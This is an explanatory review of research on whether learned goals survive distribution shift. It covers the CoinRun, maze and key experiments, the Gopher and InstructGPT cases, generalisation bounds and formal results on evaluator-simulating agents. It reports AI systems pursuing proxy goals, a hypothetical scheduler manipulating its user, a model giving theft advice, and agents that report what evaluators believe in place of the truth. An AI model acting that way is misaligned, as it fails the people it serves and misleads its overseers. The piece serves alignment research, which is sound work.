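# Do learned goals survive large distribution shifts? What research on robustness, domain generalisation and causal representation shows

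## What does it mean for a learned goal to survive a distribution shift?

Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from data, and people then use them in situations the data did not cover. A distribution shift is a difference between the data or situations a system was trained on and those it meets later. A situation drawn from a distribution other than the training distribution is out of distribution (OOD). Much of the research on these shifts is about whether a system stays accurate. Systems that act, such as robots, game-playing programs and software assistants, can also fail in another way, by staying competent in a new setting but working towards something their designers never intended. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation.

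Most training uses empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A developer collects examples, chooses a family of functions with adjustable parameters (today usually a neural network), and runs an algorithm that adjusts the parameters until the average error, or loss, on the examples is low. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that a goal learned this way may not survive a distribution shift, because two settings of the parameters can both do well on the training data and still give different outputs on new data. Which one training produces depends on the inductive biases of the network and the algorithm, meaning their built-in tendency to reach some solutions rather than others, and on chance factors such as the random starting values.

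Reinforcement learning (RL) applies the same idea to action. The learned function is a policy, a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. Actions produce numerical rewards, which add up over an episode to the return. Training adjusts the policy to increase its expected return. The policy never receives a description of what the reward was meant to encourage, and it ends up with whatever dispositions earned return in the situations it encountered during training.

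### Kinds of shift, and what makes one large

The training data come from a distribution p(x, y), where x is an input and y is its correct answer, or label. The usual taxonomy, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets out, splits p(x, y) into two factors and classifies shifts by which factor changes. Covariate shift changes how often each input appears, p(x), but not the rule that links inputs to answers, p(y | x). A diagnostic program trained on young patients faces covariate shift when it is used on old ones, provided that the same symptoms still indicate the same disease. Label shift changes how common each answer is, p(y), but not the distribution of inputs for each answer, p(x | y), as when an epidemic makes a disease more frequent without altering its symptoms. Concept shift changes p(y | x), as when a revision of the diagnostic manual changes the correct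 diagnosis for the same patient. According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), no learner can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels, because those changes originate outside the learning procedure.

These names describe the kind of shift but not its size. For a question about goals, a shift is large when new situations fall outside the range of the training data, when a correlation that the system could have relied on is reversed, when variables that were constant in training start to vary, or when the system's own optimisation takes it into states that nobody sampled.

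*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that outside the training range, prediction is harder and the usual definition of concept shift also fails. Measuring concept shift means comparing the old rule p(y | x) with the new one at the same x. Where the training distribution puts no probability, the old rule can be set to anything without changing that distribution. The average difference between the old and new rules over the new inputs is therefore arbitrary, and no sample can estimate it. Chen and Xia repair the definition by using entropic optimal transport to match each training point mainly with nearby new points, then comparing the labels across the matched pairs. This works, but someone has to supply a measure of nearness and labelled data from the new domain. Learned goals have the same problem, because training data alone don't determine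 what the designers wanted in regions the data never reached.

A reversed correlation can cause errors even on inputs that look entirely familiar. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* briefly mentions the extreme case, in which the probability of each label in a two-way classification flips, so the old and new tasks conflict directly. New variables are harder to foresee. Shah and colleagues point to the many features of the world that stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a major war or a pandemic. A learned goal may depend on any of these features, and the dependence stays hidden until the feature changes.

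A system's own optimisation can cause a distribution shift. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) warn in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a system that searches hard for high scores can take extreme actions far outside its intended range of behaviour. Sometimes greater skill alone is enough to cause a shift. In a simulation by Shah and colleagues, an agent became so good at chopping trees that it cleared the forest its reward depended on.

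### Causes, interventions and unreliable features

Causal graphs help show which relations a shift leaves intact. Each graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. An intervention is an outside change to how one or more variables are determined, with every other mechanism left unchanged. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) represent every distribution shift as an intervention that gives some set of variables a new conditional distribution. Their diagrams also contain decision nodes, whose incoming arrows show what information is available when the decision is made, and utility nodes, which represent the training objective.

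Shah and colleagues give an example that fits the scheme. They imagine an AI system that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. In a simple graph, the risk of infection influences where Alice prefers to meet, and her preference and the booking together determine whether she approves. In training, whether a booking was at a restaurant predicted her approval as well as whether it matched her preference. The pandemic intervenes on the risk of infection, and Alice now prefers video calls. She still approves of bookings that match her preference, but a restaurant booking now annoys her.

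"Restaurant" is a spurious feature here, one that predicts the target in training through a correlation that may not hold elsewhere. The match with Alice's preference is an invariant feature because its relation to the target is the same in every environment considered. Invariance therefore depends on which environments are included. For example, a scheduler that relied on the preferences typed into Alice's account would still work during the pandemic, but would fail if a thief took over the account.

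The example also shows why the standard taxonomy fits goals awkwardly. The pandemic is covariate shift if the input includes everything relevant to Alice's wishes, since the correct booking for each full description of the situation has not changed. It is concept shift if the input is only the type of venue. The designers' intended goal stayed the same, but the pandemic changed how that goal relates to a proxy. A proxy is a feature or objective that agrees with the goal in training but may not agree with it elsewhere.

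### Features, scores and goals

Most of the relevant experiments do not study goals, so it matters whether an experiment observed a classifier, a reward model or a policy. An image classifier relies on features that a shift can make uninformative. A reward model, a learned function that scores outcomes or answers in place of a human judge, can start to rank bad answers above good ones after a shift. Neither of them pursues a goal, but a policy acts, and the objective its actions serve may not carry over to the new distribution.

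*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses the planning agent PlaNet as an illustration. PlaNet has separate learned models for representing the current state, predicting what each sequence of actions would lead to (the transition model), and scoring the predicted outcomes (the reward model). It refines its plan towards the sequences with the highest predicted total reward. With a poor transition model, the agent makes mistakes, and improving that model normally helps. But if the reward model has a systematic bias, Ngo and colleagues argue, a better transition model can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong outcome.

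Few policies have such clearly separate parts, and where the parts exist, they may not agree. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) found that, in the game CoinRun, an agent's policy and its learned estimate of future reward had generalised to different proxies for the coin. Stable features are close to a necessary condition for a stable goal, because a policy that can no longer tell coins from background cannot keep seeking coins. They are not sufficient, because a policy may detect coins very well without using that information.

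### Robustness in two dimensions

Robustness is usually treated as a single quantity, the drop in performance between familiar and unfamiliar data. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposes splitting it into two axes, one for whether a system's capabilities carry over to the new situation and one for whether its objective still matches the intended one. A system that loses its capabilities and a system that competently achieves something else both score poorly on the original task.

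Separating robust capabilities from robust objectives changes what counts as an improvement. If robustness is a single scale, more of it is always better. In Mikulik's account, robust capabilities are good only to the extent that the objective is equally robust, and we might prefer some systems to be completely confused in a new setting rather than competently pursue the wrong goal. The imagined scheduler is an example of robust capabilities with the wrong goal. It has learned that Alice would prefer a video call, but it uses its conversational skill to persuade her to meet at the restaurant.

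Mikulik conceded that the two axes had no obvious grounding in measurable quantities, and readers of the note disputed whether they could have one. One objection was that behaviour alone does not determine whether a failure is one of capability or of objective. If an observer assumes that a robot plans perfectly when it actually plans badly, the reward inferred from its behaviour will be some odd one for which the bad plan is optimal. The capability failure then looks like an objective failure. The reply was that observers usually have more than behaviour to go on, because they can retrain the system briefly or prompt it differently and see whether the missing skill appears. That seems right for practical purposes, though it makes the division between capability and objective depend on which extra experiments someone has run.

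### Two definitions of goal misgeneralisation

Langosco and colleagues turned the idea into a formal test for RL. They call the reward used in training the intended objective, and the reward that the system appears to optimise after the shift its behavioural objective. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns low intended reward in the new environment and its behaviour there is goal-directed. To judge the second condition they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the path the system takes. The "agent" explanation supposes that the system is pursuing some reward function R, and averages over candidates:

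p(τ | agent) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R),

where η(R) is the prior probability of each candidate. The "device" explanation averages in the same way over fixed rules that optimise nothing. If the agent explanation gives the observed paths higher probability on average, the behaviour counts as goal-directed.

They checked this in a small grid world where any accessible square could be the goal. One policy reliably walked to the place where the goal used to be. Its negative log probability was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation (lower means a better fit), giving a 99.99% probability that it was an agent. Another policy got lost when its starting point moved. Its figures were 72 and 69, giving about a 7% probability that it was an agent. The test therefore separates the two failures in this small environment. It generally can't be computed in larger ones, as Langosco and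 colleagues acknowledge, and a useful prior over objectives is hard to write down.

Shah and colleagues give a looser definition, meant to cover any learning system, including language models that answer from a few examples. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if it performs the corresponding task well there. A system is capable of a task if a little tuning, through a changed prompt or brief extra training, gets it to perform the task well. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the system is capable of the intended task in the new setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

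The added requirement is that the system could have done the right thing. Take a delivery robot that drives smoothly to yesterday's address because its camera cannot read today's label. It acts in a goal-directed way and earns little reward, which satisfies Langosco and colleagues. Under the definition of Shah and colleagues it is a capability failure, unless slight tuning would enable it to read the label. The stricter definition picks out the more worrying cases, at the price of resting on a notion of capability that Shah and colleagues themselves call provisional. (Friedl and colleagues have since given a formal version in terms of causal diagrams.)

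### Why behaviour does not prove an inner goal

Neither definition requires the system to contain a goal. Hubinger and colleagues use the word "optimiser" only for systems that search internally among options for those that score high on a stored objective. They illustrate the difference with a bottle cap. An observer could describe the cap as optimising for keeping water in the bottle, but the cap's designer did the searching, not the cap. In this weak sense, every object has a behavioural objective, even if that objective is only to behave as it does.

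The gap matters because a behavioural objective describes a system only in the situations where someone has observed it. Two internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour in every test so far and different behaviour after the next shift. If a system searches for outcomes that score high on an objective stored inside it, Hubinger and colleagues expect its behaviour after a shift to serve that objective more robustly than the one used to train it, because the system computes its actions directly from the stored objective. On their account, whether a system searches in this way depends on its internal structure, not its input-output behaviour. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behaviour can identify a goal in principle only under strong assumptions: everything is observable, the system maximises utility optimally,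 the observer can design the system's environments, and the system generalises perfectly to new ones. The last assumption presupposes what a study of distribution shift is trying to find out. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical limits on such prediction even for agents that act on a model of the world.

Behaviour after a shift can still be predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects, a choice the agents had never faced in training. The researchers fitted one score per object to some of each agent's choices. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would pick more often. The scores describe stable preferences in behaviour,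 but they don't show what computation produces the choices.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, either from behaviour or from internal states. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its goal can always be described more finely. This is a strong argument against claims to have found *the* goal of a system, but a weaker one against an experiment that only compares two candidate goals in a situation where they would lead to different actions.

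### Four tests for any result

Robustness experiments are rarely designed to make this comparison. Four questions help to judge how much we can learn about goals from a given result.

1. Does the shift separate the goal from the proxy? It does so only in distinguishing situations, where pursuing the proxy gives a worse result than pursuing the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the dangerous pattern by two proportions: such situations make up a share close to zero of training and close to one of deployment. If they are absent from the test as well, a perfect score is compatible with either goal.

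2. Does the experiment measure competence separately? A fall in accuracy or return cannot by itself distinguish a system that has broken from one that is succeeding at something else. A separate record of what the system did achieve, or a brief retraining to see whether the intended skill is still available, can tell them apart.

3. Does the shift leave the training range? Many shifts only change the proportions in which familiar groups appear. A method that copes with those has shown nothing yet about regions where, as Chen and Xia's argument implies, the training data do not fix the right answer.

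4. Does anything optimise against the learned object? A reward model may score a fixed collection of answers well and still fail once a policy trains against it, since the policy searches for whatever scores high, errors included. Ngo and colleagues cite language models that learned to produce text with very high scores from the reward model and poor ones from human raters. A test on a fixed collection applies none of that pressure.

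## What happens when trained agents meet a shift that separates the goal from a proxy?

The first experiments designed to separate a learned goal from its proxy used simple video games. A group at the 2021 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, wanted examples that would convince other machine-learning researchers that agents really can pursue the proxy instead of the goal. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) described four cases, and Langosco and colleagues published a fuller study the next year.

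The games come from Procgen, a benchmark in which a program generates each level, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few layouts. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen. Most trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm. The researchers then changed one feature of the game and observed how the agents behaved without further training.

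### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. In the test levels, Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still crossed the levels competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end.

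Competence is easy to check here because staying alive takes the same skills wherever the coin is. A capability failure in the same game looks quite different. In their talk slides, Langosco and colleagues produce one by changing the image's contrast, which corrupts what the agent sees.

It is harder to tell whether the agents ignored the coin completely, since an agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by making the coin invisible. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, so it may still have attracted them a little. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm (V-MPO) and a network with memory. Across ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes each, their agents earned almost the same average reward whether or not the coin was visible.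 The failure therefore isn't limited to one algorithm, though any remaining attraction to the coin may depend on which algorithm is used.

Both groups also found that a little variety in training helps a lot. Langosco and colleagues got much better results when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. That is about 2,000 levels out of 100,000, and they are the same kind of level as the test, so this result shows that agents can learn from rare examples of the shift, not that they can cope with an unseen one. The replication by Shah and colleagues is more informative about unseen shifts, because agents that had seen the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect it anywhere, including places where it had never appeared in training.

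Adam Shimi, commenting on the 2021 report, noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of randomly placed coins rose. He guessed that they had learned that running right was not enough before they became good at anything more complicated. If so, a modest amount of variety can make agents less likely to run right regardless of the coin but more likely to die or get stuck, and a single score would not separate the two failures.

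### Which proxy did the agent learn?

The agents might have been aiming for the end of the level, heading for the wall there, or simply moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, whose estimates of future reward guide the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images taken at different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the runs with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the agent passed the wall, but the actor kept moving the agent onward.

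So the agent's actor and critic had learned different proxies, and neither was the coin. Langosco and colleagues point out that a policy might therefore learn the wrong objective even if the critic has the correct values. The wall test also suggests that the actor was not aiming for the coin's original location, contrary to a common summary of the experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for instance, uses the coin to illustrate goal misgeneralisation and describes the agent as navigating to that location.

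The agent may also have been unable to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. jbkjr and Langosco looked for evidence of this inside a CoinRun network that other researchers had studied. The coin appeared to raise the network's value estimate on ordinary levels, but generally not on levels where the coin had moved. Jacob Hilton, one of the researchers behind the earlier analysis, pointed out that the network had trained on an older version of the game with slightly different graphics, so the test images were unfamiliar in more ways than intended. He added that the coin's influence had probably fallen both because the early layers detected it less well and because the later layers gave it less weight.

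Hilton still had no doubt that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level. But his point affects whether its behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation. An agent that sees the coin and runs past it counts under every definition, but one that can't see the coin counts under Shah and colleagues' definition only if a little extra training would restore the missing skill. The experiments with small amounts of variety hint that it might, but those agents trained on varied levels from the start, and nobody briefly retrained a finished agent.

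### The cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in generated mazes, always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at varying points in a region around the corner, and tried steadily larger regions. Agents trained with larger regions did better on the test, but they kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because the corner was already an unreliable guide to the cheese in those mazes.

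Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) analysed one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. In its training mazes, the cheese could be anywhere in the top right five-by-five block. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the path to the cheese split from the path to the top right corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it was far from ignoring the cheese.

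A simple statistical model with three distances as inputs predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. Straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after allowing for the number of steps, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby makes the agent more likely to go to it. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues.

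Mini and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that influence this choice. One layer halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a small grid of numbers that roughly maps the maze. Eleven of these channels appeared to track the cheese. The researchers replaced the contents of these channels with values recorded in a different maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Setting a single number in one channel to a high value was often enough to send the mouse to the matching part of the maze.

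This control had limits. Squares far from the usual route to the top right were hard to target, and moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. But the experiment makes it unlikely that the agent failed in the maze simply because it lacked the ability to pursue the cheese. The network could register cheese outside the corner and had a working mechanism for approaching it, but it still went to the corner in many mazes.

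### Ambiguous objects and surplus keys

A second maze experiment tested colour against shape, with location no longer a factor. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time (in 102 trials, leaving out mazes where the red line blocked the way). Training never settled whether colour or shape mattered, so whether this is a failure depends on what the designers intended. The result is better read as a measurement of the network's bias. Brown and Young found the opposite bias in their own mazes, where shape usually outweighed colour.

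In the last of the four environments, the agent collects keys to open chests, and only the chests give reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to pick up all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

This is weaker evidence than the coin or cheese results. Collecting surplus keys only delays the agent, and at the discount rate used in training, a 100-step detour lowers the value of a later chest by about 10%. The agent also sometimes got stuck trying to collect the pictures of keys in its own inventory display, which looks more like a perceptual mistake than a preference. The average return was far lower on the test levels than in training, but that doesn't show how much of the drop came from needless collecting and how much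 from getting stuck. Shimi suggested that the behaviour could also be described as "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", which would be an inefficient way of pursuing the intended goal rather than a different goal.

### Following a bad guide

Shah and colleagues found their best example by accident. In a simulated 3D world, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it and to remember the route after the bot disappeared. In the test, a new partner visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent followed it, losing reward throughout, and scored far below a policy that moved at random.

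The agent still navigated obstacles skilfully. When its view was flipped upside down, by contrast, it lost that skill and got stuck near the top of the map. The agent also received its past rewards as an input, so it had information that something was wrong.

"Follow the partner" is nevertheless a simple rule, and training had never penalised it. An extra training objective even rewarded the network for predicting the partner's position, though not for following the partner. Shah and colleagues list this agent's capabilities as moving through the environment and imitating another agent. They don't list working out the correct order while a misleading partner is present, so this case meets their stricter definition less clearly than it first appears to.

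Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, stress that they did not design the behaviour, which makes it more interesting than an engineered failure. The test was still a deliberate worst case because the partner was always wrong. A partner that was wrong only some of the time would have done less damage.

### Shifts that come from the agent's own success

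Shah and colleagues describe two small grid worlds in which the level stays the same. In one, the agent gains reward for eating apples and loses reward when a monster catches it. Shields give no reward, but they destroy monsters on contact. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them, so collecting shields was useful. When the test episodes ran for 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when they should have been eating apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on the full 200.

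The short-episode agents collected fewer apples and more shields than the others, but they did not pursue shields alone, so their behaviour falls somewhere between the intended goal and the proxy. Training contained the information needed to tell the two apart, because the agents earned reward for apples and never for shields, although the distinction made little difference to their score within 25 steps. The monsters also get occasional double moves so that they outrun the agent, which makes running away a poor alternative to shields and the setting less natural.

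The other grid world is the forest that an agent clears as it gets better at chopping. The forest holds at most ten trees, and the chance that a new one appears depends on how many are standing. Shah and colleagues' formula puts that chance at about 29% with nine trees, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. Their agent learns continuously, and its forest is never reset. They periodically placed the agent in test forests with a fixed number of trees and compared its harvest with those of a random policy and a greedy one, so that they could measure its behaviour separately from the state of its own forest.

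At first the agent was so bad at chopping trees that getting better always increased its reward. It then cleared the forest in most of the 256 parallel copies of the environment. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to leave trees alone when six or fewer remained. In versions where an empty forest could never regrow, the agent could not recover.

It is less clear that the agent had the wrong goal. The agent took a long time to learn restraint, so it probably could not yet chop sustainably when it cleared the forest. An equally good explanation is that it had the right goal but had not yet learned how its actions affected future trees, which would make this a capability failure.

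### Two cases from language models

Shah and colleagues argued that the problem extends beyond RL, and supported this with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten worked examples in which a computer evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3 after asking for the unknown values. Every example had two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, asking about the right number of variables. When there were none, it still asked a question before answering, such as what 6 was when given 6 + 2.

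The researchers describe the misgeneralised goal as asking at least one question before giving an answer, although the prompt's instructions were for the computer to give the value once all the variables were known. Imitation explains this behaviour well enough. All ten examples opened with a question, and a model that continues text in the style of what came before will open with one too. Gopher also made an arithmetic error in one transcript, where it worked out 6 + u as −4 when u was −4. I think this is evidence about how models pick up patterns from examples, with little bearing on whether they have goals.

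The other case concerns InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI tuned with human feedback to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. One explanation is that tuning mostly covered innocent questions, where an informative answer was always the right one, so the model learned to be informative in general. But the people rating answers during training were told to put helpfulness above the other two aims. They might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the model did what training rewarded. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that ratings of such answers were probably inconsistent. Shah and colleagues list this case only as a possible example because, unlike in the coin and cheese cases, the training signal for these questions is unknown.

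### Were the failures made to order?

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers chose a proxy first and then built a shift that would expose it. This is a reasonable way to show that such failures can happen, but it doesn't show how often they do. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest estimating the frequency by varying the features that stayed fixed during training, one by one, and counting how many of the changes cause a failure of this type. They also say on their demonstration page that the CoinRun video clips are cherry-picked, though the averages in the paper are not.

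Experiments in later environments have strengthened the basic finding. For example, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reproduced the corner-seeking failure in new grid worlds under ordinary training in 2025. These worlds are still small and have a known proxy, so the results confirm that the failure is repeatable but give little evidence of how common it is.

The term "goal misgeneralisation" has also been applied to cases that may not fit it. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents a policy as a readable decision tree that solves a grid task in which the agent has to reach a goal near lava. The researchers could see from the tree that the policy would fail if the layout changed, and the agent got stuck when they moved the goal or the lava. They call this goal misgeneralisation, and Marton (2026) keeps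 the term for the case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*. But an agent that gets stuck isn't competently pursuing anything, so this is a capability failure unless the agent was heading for some other target. The case is still useful because it shows that a readable policy can reveal such a failure in advance.

### Goals or shortcuts?

Some of these agents may not have learned a goal at all. A network can pick up a shortcut, a rule that links a convenient cue to an action and happens to work in training. jbkjr and Langosco describe the CoinRun proxy both as an outcome ("get to the end of the level") and as a simple pattern of action ("move right"), and only the first sounds like a goal. Shah and colleagues apply "goal misgeneralisation" even more broadly, to an image classifier that recognises wolves by the snow in the background. Used this way, the term adds little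 to "relies on the wrong feature".

Langosco and colleagues ran the formal test that separates agents from devices on grid-world paths they had scripted to imitate each type of behaviour, not on paths from trained networks, so it doesn't settle whether trained networks are agents. They also say that their experiments do not show a network searching internally for ways to achieve a stored objective.

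The environments differ in how much a shortcut can explain. Every CoinRun level runs from left to right, so an agent that keeps moving right and reacts to whatever is in front of it will reach the end without representing the end. The agent's behaviour at the permeable wall fits this explanation, because it didn't stop or turn back after passing the place where the coin used to be. A simple shortcut explains less in generated mazes, where an agent that always moved up and right would soon hit a dead end. Reaching the corner in maze after maze requires detours that lead away from it. The network that Mini and colleagues studied also has an internal signal for the cheese, and editing that signal can redirect the agent's route, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by a goal. But the strength of the cheese's pull depends on how near it is, so we should not think of the agent as carrying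 one fixed objective from maze to maze.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* makes a similar distinction between shortcut policies and shortcut reward functions. When conditions change again, an agent that has only a rule should fail once the cue disappears or the usual action stops working, while an agent pursuing an outcome should find another way to reach it. We could test this by taking an agent that already misgeneralises, blocking its normal route to the proxy, and seeing whether it finds a new one. Among the CoinRun experiments, the one with the permeable wall comes closest to this test, but it removed an obstacle instead of adding one.

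## Can training data settle which goal is learned?

In the coin and maze games, an agent could earn high reward in training by pursuing either the goal or a proxy. Several mathematical results show how general this problem is. The oldest results set an upper limit on how much a classifier's error can rise when the data change.

### A guarantee that runs out

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for a family of classifiers that answer yes or no. A source domain supplies the training data, and a target domain is where someone wants to use the result. A classifier's error is the share of inputs it gets wrong. Apart from a correction for finite samples, every classifier in the family satisfies

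target error ≤ source error + d/2 + λ.

Here λ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the family achieves. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs. The divergence d is twice the largest difference between those two shares for any pair.

The proof compares the trained classifier with the one that achieves λ. In the source domain, the rate at which the two disagree is at most the sum of their error rates. By the definition of d, this rate is at most d/2 higher in the target domain. The trained classifier's target error is at most the target disagreement rate plus the other classifier's target error. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

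If the family contains one classifier that uses the intended feature and another that uses a proxy, and they agree on every source input but disagree on every target input, then d/2 is 1. The bound still holds, but it doesn't limit the target error, because no error rate can exceed 1. A large neural network is flexible enough that such pairs will often exist when a shift moves inputs outside the training range.

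A reversed correlation can instead make the bound uninformative through λ. If the inputs stay the same and every label flips, d is zero, but each classifier's source and target errors add up to 1, so λ is 1. Ben-David and colleagues note that a large λ means no classifier does well in both domains. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that went for the coin would do well in both training and the test. By analogy, CoinRun has a small λ and a large d. A good solution exists, but the training data don't single it out.

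An empty bound does not mean that a model will fail. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, evaluated existing bounds on image-classification tasks and found all of them empty. Much of the looseness came from the finite-sample terms, especially where they interacted with the measure of shift, so the bounds are loose partly because of the mathematical tools used to derive them.

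Making d smaller does not solve the problem either. Some methods do this by training a network to produce similar internal features for source and target inputs. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives a small example in which such an objective reaches its minimum while the target error is arbitrarily bad. This could happen, for example, if a network matched target cats with source dogs. The two domains' features would then be similar, but λ would rise.

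### Equally accurate models that differ after a shift

The bound covers every classifier in the family, including ones that no real training run would produce. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) studies the models that training does produce. It calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This is a problem when those models behave differently on data from other distributions.

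Repeated training runs of an underspecified pipeline can have different defects, whereas runs on data that reward the wrong feature should all share the same defect. For example, one skin-lesion classifier relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information missing from the photographs, in which case the most accurate model for those photographs has to use the ink.

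A simple epidemic model shows how the same data can fit parameter values that lead to very different forecasts. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. The early data determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.4 with D = 5 days and β = 0.25 with D = 20 days both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day. But in the standard model, infections peak at about 15% of the population in the first case and 48% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the starting value of D in the fitting procedure.

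They then trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. On the standard ImageNet test, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the standard test did not reliably predict which models would do better on the pixelated images. Most of the drop in accuracy was common to all 50 models, so the seed explains only a small part of it.

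Models that perform similarly well on a task can differ considerably in how much they rely on a spurious proxy. D'Amour and colleagues made 100 versions of the language model BERT by running the initial training five times and then further training 20 separate copies of each result. All 100 were similarly good at judging whether two sentences had similar meanings, but they differed in how closely they associated professions with gender. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

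### When two goals reward the same behaviour

Friedl and colleagues apply the argument to goals. They treat an agent as a map that assigns a policy to every shift, where a shift is an intervention on their causal diagram. An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy for each one is optimal.

Let S be the training distributions, U the training objective and Ũ a rival objective. Training is ambiguous between U and Ũ if the same policies are optimal for both on every distribution in S. The rival diverges substantially if, on some distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very suboptimal for U. (There is no numerical threshold for "very".)

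An agent then misgeneralises its goal if it meets two conditions:

1. On S, it is robustly capable with respect to U.
2. On the new distributions, it is robustly capable with respect to some Ũ, but its policies are very suboptimal for U.

Their example is an agent that learns to label code as correct or incorrect. A human engineer supplies the training labels, all of which are correct. U rewards the correct label, and Ũ rewards whatever label the engineer would give, so the same answers are optimal for both on the training code. The shift introduces adversarial code with failures too subtle for the engineer to find. If half of the new programs contained such a failure and the rest were sound, an agent that predicted the engineer's labels would be wrong half the time.

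In Lemma 1, Friedl and colleagues prove the general result that if training may output any agent that is robustly capable on S, and S is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, then training may output an agent that misgeneralises its goal. The result follows almost directly from the assumptions. They consider an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for U on S, so training may output it. By the definition of divergence, it does very badly by U on some new distribution.

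### When the evaluator makes mistakes

The engineer's labels can depend only on what the engineer can observe or infer. Friedl and colleagues call an agent honest if it reports the answer it considers most likely, and an evaluation simulator if it reports what the evaluator would believe. They prove one result for evaluators who make mistakes during training and another for those who don't.

The first depends on whether the mistakes are learnable. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent sees, the best prediction of the evaluator's answer differs from the best estimate of the truth. An engineer who always overlooks a certain kind of bug makes learnable mistakes, but one who mislabels one program in fifty at random does not, because the truth is still the best prediction of the label. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation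 simulator.

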